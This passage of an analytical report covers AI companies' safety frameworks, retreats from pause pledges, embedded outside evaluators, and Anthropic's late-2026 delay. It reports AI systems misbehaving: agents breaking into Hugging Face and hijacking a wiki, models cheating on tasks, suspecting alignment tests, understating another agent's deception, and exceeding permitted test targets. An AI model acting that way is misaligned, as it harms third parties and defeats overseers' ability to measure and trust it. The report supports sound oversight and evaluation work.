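A safety framework discloses a company's practices and can also commit it to holding back a model. Under OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, the company could not release a model if its risk was still rated high after safeguards were added. If the risk was still rated critical, the top level, OpenAI had to stop developing the model further. These rules applied regardless of what other companies did.

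OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. The new version keeps only two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

The most disputed clause covers what happens if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, provided that it:

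1. rigorously confirms that this has happened;
2. judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
3. publicly acknowledges the change;
4. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

OpenAI reasoned that its safeguards can prevent less harm once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere. This is correct, though incomplete. If anyone can get help with a weapon from one model, refusing the same help in another protects few people.

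Critics worry that if every company reasons like this, the least careful developer will end up setting the standard for everyone. In the 2026 index, one reviewer objected that the framework makes OpenAI's requirements depend on its competitors' behaviour, and reviewers saw the same problem across the industry. If one developer released a model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own to slightly above that level, and a third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI to justify lowering its own.

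The four conditions slow this process down, and the duty to announce a change would at least let critics object to it. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold. The institute also complains that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI appears not to have used the exception so far.

Other changes drew criticism too. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, such as mass political manipulation, as a risk under the framework and said it would address it through its usage rules and other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a general requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this off its list of changes. OpenAI did test fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b four months later. Zhu found that OpenAI had also removed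 its promise to enable outside research and government access without mentioning the removal.

The new framework was better in some respects. It explains how OpenAI chooses which risks to track, and it requires a written report on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, as well as one on its capabilities. This partly answers critics who complain that companies say a model is safe without explaining why, although OpenAI didn't credit them. In July 2025, the institute listed the framework among OpenAI's strengths because it described a more robust approach to managing risk.

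### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest framework of its kind and contained the best-known promise to halt release or training. Anthropic said it would not release a model that reached a capability threshold before the company had the required safeguards, and would pause training if it could not make the model safe enough to keep.

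The promise was never quite absolute. Since October 2024, a footnote in the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so OpenAI's exception was not a new idea. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also changed a requirement it would soon have to meet, narrowing the range of insiders against whom it had to protect the model from theft. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that safety policies aren't supposed to work by lowering the bar at the last minute.

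In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many of the strictest safeguards into its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It says it will delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

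The old policy required Anthropic to stop whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, apart from the exception in the footnote. The new one lets Anthropic continue if it is level with or behind its competitors. The promise to stop may therefore not apply in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that nobody would benefit if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic gave further reasons when it published the policy: its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

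These reasons deserve to be taken seriously, because a company that stops alone does leave frontier development to others. Google's chief executive had made a similar argument about the 2023 pause letter. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its promise was valuable because it was meant to hold even when keeping it hurt the company. One reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

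Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that the change was understandable, but he took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

Version 3.0 did adopt several things outsiders wanted. Anthropic promised to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of its safety work, and to get outside reviews of the reports in some circumstances. This made routine what it had tried with METR in 2025. The Future of Life Institute also credits the policy with providing for third-party checks on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures.

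The revision adopted some outside requests but also reversed an earlier promise. Anthropic gave outsiders more information about its decisions, so the public may learn sooner if a future report concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate. But Anthropic also removed the rule that would have required it to stop in that case.

Someone who reads only the index's grades can easily miss such an exchange and conclude that a framework has become stronger. Anthropic's safety framework was graded C in July 2025 and C+ that December. In July 2026, after the company had dropped its promise to pause, the grade rose to B-, the highest of any company. The reviewers thought the framework was the most detailed, with better definitions and clearer responsibilities, and these advantages apparently outweighed the loss of the promise.

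### The retreat in July 2026

Other companies besides Anthropic and OpenAI retreated. The July 2026 index reports that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had weakened its own. Only seven months earlier, METR had counted eight frameworks with a commitment to halt development, though such commitments vary in strength.

The same four companies were also publishing longer and more detailed frameworks, mainly because laws in California and Europe required them. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to its framework after the EU code of practice named it a systemic risk. The institute later listed this as progress. Such laws may also discourage strict promises. California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it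 can be fined for breaking. No company has given this as its reason for promising less.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were now planning to release models even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the wording of the frameworks. OpenAI's exception applies only if lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the danger, and Anthropic still promises to keep up with its competitors. But neither framework now rules out a release that the company's original policy would have forbidden.

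Meanwhile, company leaders were speaking more favourably about slowing down. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

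Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had answered it, after showing little interest at first. Five of the nine did so in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. This shows that some companies care enough about their grades to spend time on the questions. Tegmark's claim may well be true, but he gave no example of a decision that changed, and he has an interest in the index's success. The five companies that answered included all four that had weakened their pledges.

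Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel might grade every company harshly, but that wouldn't explain why the reviewers thought one framework had improved and another had not.

Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises companies that release open-weight models. Its customers decide how to adapt and use these models, and can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that independent scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few companies that decide in private what is safe.

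The objection is partly fair, since a developer has little control over a model once it has been downloaded, and the institute assesses whether companies prevent users from removing safeguards through further training. But Mistral also got an F for having no safety framework, and an open-weight developer can publish one as easily as any other company. Meta, which had released open models for years, got a C- in that domain.

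Mistral is not especially open about how it builds its models, either. Stanford's researchers found that developers of open-weight models generally disclose more than others, but the Mistral model they assessed in 2025 was available only through the company's service. Mistral earned none of the 34 points for disclosing what went into the model.

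## The promise to let outside evaluators work inside the companies

A safety framework works only if staff follow it, and outsiders have mostly had to take the companies' word that they do. On 12 September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. By mid-October a METR team was working in Anthropic's offices, although Anthropic could still redact what the team published. OpenAI's programme followed in November and was narrower than its chief executive had promised.

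### Earlier requests for deeper access

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly in their final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three objections to this. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the finished model reveals little about those. A model may also detect a test and behave better than usual.

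Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, credits these points to others, including a paper from January 2024 and an article METR published in January 2025. Apollo also had an interest in making the case, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

OpenAI had already given outside evaluators some access beyond final tests. Since GPT-5, it has let METR and Apollo read some of its models' written reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives two examples of how a score alone can mislead. In one, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting those successes.

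The other example comes from Apollo, which tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, and the answers alone gave no sign that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends). Its reasoning contained clear signs of this suspicion in 52 per cent of the samples, compared with none in a control condition.

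OpenAI's recommendations in May covered how to design and report such tests. They did not call for letting evaluators watch a model's training or question staff about the company's controls. OpenAI's agents then attacked another company, and less than four months after the recommendations, Sam Altman promised far more than they had called for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score them.

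The investigators worked under tight limits. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data turned out to be incomplete. They could examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, although the activity had begun earlier and continued afterwards. Their seven questions did not include whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could also redact the report.

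There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, even though versions of that model had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI paid for the computing, worth roughly $400,000. In one case, GPT-5.6's summary understated how deceptive an agent had been, though METR had no specific evidence that this was intentional.

Critics complained that OpenAI was getting credit for an independent inquiry whose terms it had largely set. The criticism is fair, but the public still learned much more than it would have from OpenAI's account alone. The inquiry's limits are also a good argument for embedded evaluators, who would already be inside a company when something went wrong and wouldn't have to negotiate access afterwards.

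Researchers also discovered that OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier incident in which its agents hijacked a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, Nolan reports. An evaluator with the right to report incidents might have made this public sooner.

Companies do have some good reasons to set rules for outside testers, besides protecting their secrets and image. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond their permitted targets during tests by UK AISI and by Irregular, a security company. UK AISI counted 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest involving models from another developer, which OpenAI did not name. At Irregular, a configuration mistake had connected a test to the internet, and a model attacked a real website whose address happened to match that of its fictional target. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope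 of outside tests and when it lets testers lower a model's safeguards.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in September that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's pledge

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. Coxon wrote in a resignation post that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Several current employees publicly backed the post. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent.

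Fortune had covered the resignation by 9 September. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Nolan, the access was to be permanent and equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and the evaluators could publish their findings without editorial control by the company.

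The pledge was the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone.

Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

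Coxon's resignation was not among Amodei's reasons, though it may well have affected when he published. METR's investigation is more likely to have influenced the pledge. Amodei linked to it when he described how the agents behaved, named METR as the kind of evaluator he wanted, and published 17 days after METR's report. But he might have reached the same view from the incident itself, which was public before METR investigated it. People had been asking for deeper access since at least January 2024, so good arguments were evidently not enough without an alarming example.

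### Altman matches the pledge

Altman promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on the same day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes this as a response to Anthropic's pledge. The matching wording and date make it very likely that a competitor's move was the immediate cause, although OpenAI was also under heavy criticism over Hugging Face.

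Amodei has long hoped for this kind of effect, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how he encourages it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If so, an outside critic who persuades one developer may indirectly influence its rivals too.

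Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk also reacted favourably. But Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei was sincere, a company can withdraw a promise that no law requires it to keep. Anthropic had done so seven months earlier, when it dropped its commitment to pause.

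### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the companies also committed to internal monitoring.

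The Accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding". It refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that it was just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord's commitment on evaluators is weaker than the September pledges. In Anthropic's summary, the companies agreed "to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". A company could do that by hiring an auditor for a short job with a narrow brief. Amodei had promised evaluators permanent access and a right to publish. The difference mattered in November because OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord and, as Mowshowitz noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge.

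### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose METR and Apollo Research, which had tested its models before. It also chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
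| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and provisionally its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |

OpenAI gives each group what it thinks the assessment needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will look for attempts at subversion during training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of its models. It will also check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

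METR will examine samples from different stages of the training run, including records of what the company's monitors flagged, and look for failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project that assesses OpenAI's tests more than its models. Transluce's staff will study how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

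This is deeper access than METR had for its review of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. METR and Apollo can now study models during training, as critics of final tests had asked. But every assessment has a fixed subject, and the Apollo and Transluce projects have an end date.

Goodfire least resembles an independent evaluator. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Helping OpenAI debug its training could still make its models safer, but the public won't learn much from it.

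### What the assessors may publish

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. It may not do so merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the programme's procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

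The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo may not publish information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records or if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and that this limited what Apollo could conclude.

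Such a rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken or see only part of a problem, and a published rumour would be hard to correct. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they know something the company hasn't written down. METR could contact Anthropic's staff privately in 2025, whereas Apollo has to involve OpenAI if an employee who doesn't have prior approval approaches Apollo.

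### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Safety researchers told Huo that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thought talking to employees was important because "they tell you what you're missing."

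Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's September message "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak was in a dispute with OpenAI, but he had first-hand experience of the Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees OpenAI has not yet approved, and can ask the company to confirm things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

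OpenAI is right that standards are lacking, as Anthropic had written in September. It is also unclear what "employee-like" means at a company that keeps some projects secret from most of its own staff. But Altman chose the phrase, and very few employees work without Slack or need permission before a colleague can tell them about a problem. The lack of standards may explain why OpenAI started with short trials, but not why it announced something different from what it had promised.

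Mowshowitz's mixed verdict seems about right. The assessors are credible, they are studying important subjects, and no law forced OpenAI to admit them, but the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI has partly adopted what critics asked for. If it does not give assessors deeper access after these trials, Altman's pledge will be another promise that a company has weakened.

### What Anthropic has delivered

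On 18 September, Anthropic announced a surprising choice for its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The money may help, because few organisations have enough skilled staff to assess a frontier developer. But Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has less reason than a nonprofit to publish alarming findings.

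Anthropic then announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face itself. It wrote that evaluators should be independent, which included holding no equity in the company they assess.

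Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of no editorial control. The company could answer that removing a secret is different from changing a conclusion, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the first results.

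### METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research

On 5 November METR published two documents about whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Earlier in the year, METR had criticised the staff survey that Anthropic relied on for this question. This time METR saw extensive non-public data and a private version of Anthropic's August risk report.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR, an evaluator that Anthropic had let in, also said publicly that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

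In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as uncertain as METR about what it meant.

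Anthropic said it was redacting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable safety argument if rapid progress is dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't tell which purpose mattered more in a given case.

Readers therefore get METR's verdict without most of the evidence for it, and this omission matters more because the evidence was open to interpretation. They do have a better guarantee than before that the verdict is METR's own. METR had the right to disclose any redactions Anthropic made and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR's summary of these terms mentions no general veto, which the terms of its spring reviews included.

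Huo reports that METR's account of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its work made people in the field worry about how close developers were to recursive self-improvement. Some of them called for new regulation. It is harder to tell whether METR's access has changed anything inside Anthropic, because the company has not publicly attributed any specific change in its training or monitoring to the embedded team.

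Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to giving evaluators the access it pledged. It let them study a question that embarrassed the company, and they published an unwelcome answer. But it has delivered clearly less on publication than Amodei promised.

### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its next generation of models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had pushed back training by at least six weeks and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also describes a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

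Either way, Anthropic was holding back a product, although it was under no obligation to do so.

Amodei said Anthropic would use the delay to improve the model's alignment and to make its weights harder to steal. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone copying the model would need them. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Because this takes people away from building models, the response is unlikely to be purely symbolic.

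He also proposed laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Under one proposal, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic said it would try this with a 14-day wait.

Amodei still rejected a general halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". In his September essay, he had argued that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers now had plenty to study and could use the extra time well.

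Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a long slowdown would probably need an international agreement. Lifland wanted the industry to pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted without argument that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs.

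### Did outside criticism contribute to the pause?

Anthropic was under unusual pressure when it announced the delay. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in the preceding months. In mid-November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and that day more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon spoke to the crowd. Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after the protest and 25 days after METR's assessment.

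The timing and some of the content fit a response to criticism. Nolan presents the proposed waiting period as an attempt to address concerns about recursive self-improvement, which was the subject of the protest. But the protesters had asked for a ban, which goes much further than a 14-day wait. Anthropic named no critic as a reason for the delay. Amodei said that it was proactive and that no particular incident had caused it. According to Ortutay, he said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

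Amodei's earlier statements support the strongest rival explanation, that the delay may have been the next step in a plan Anthropic already had. In September, two months before either METR's assessment or the protest, he had called for slower development and named recursive self-improvement as his first concern. Anthropic had also been moving staff to safety work for some time. METR's team had been inside the company since October and may have had some influence on any such plan, but there is no public evidence of this.

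Money may have made the decision easier, since Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and could afford to wait a few weeks. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. There were also rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought the claims overblown. Amodei also denied that an incident had caused the delay, which makes the rumours less likely to explain it.

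Criticism from former employees and safety researchers probably contributed to the six-week delay, because Anthropic recruits from the same community and Amodei regards its reputation there as an important advantage. But the evidence is much weaker than for Anthropic's reversal over the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5, since no public statement or document connects the delay to any particular critic.
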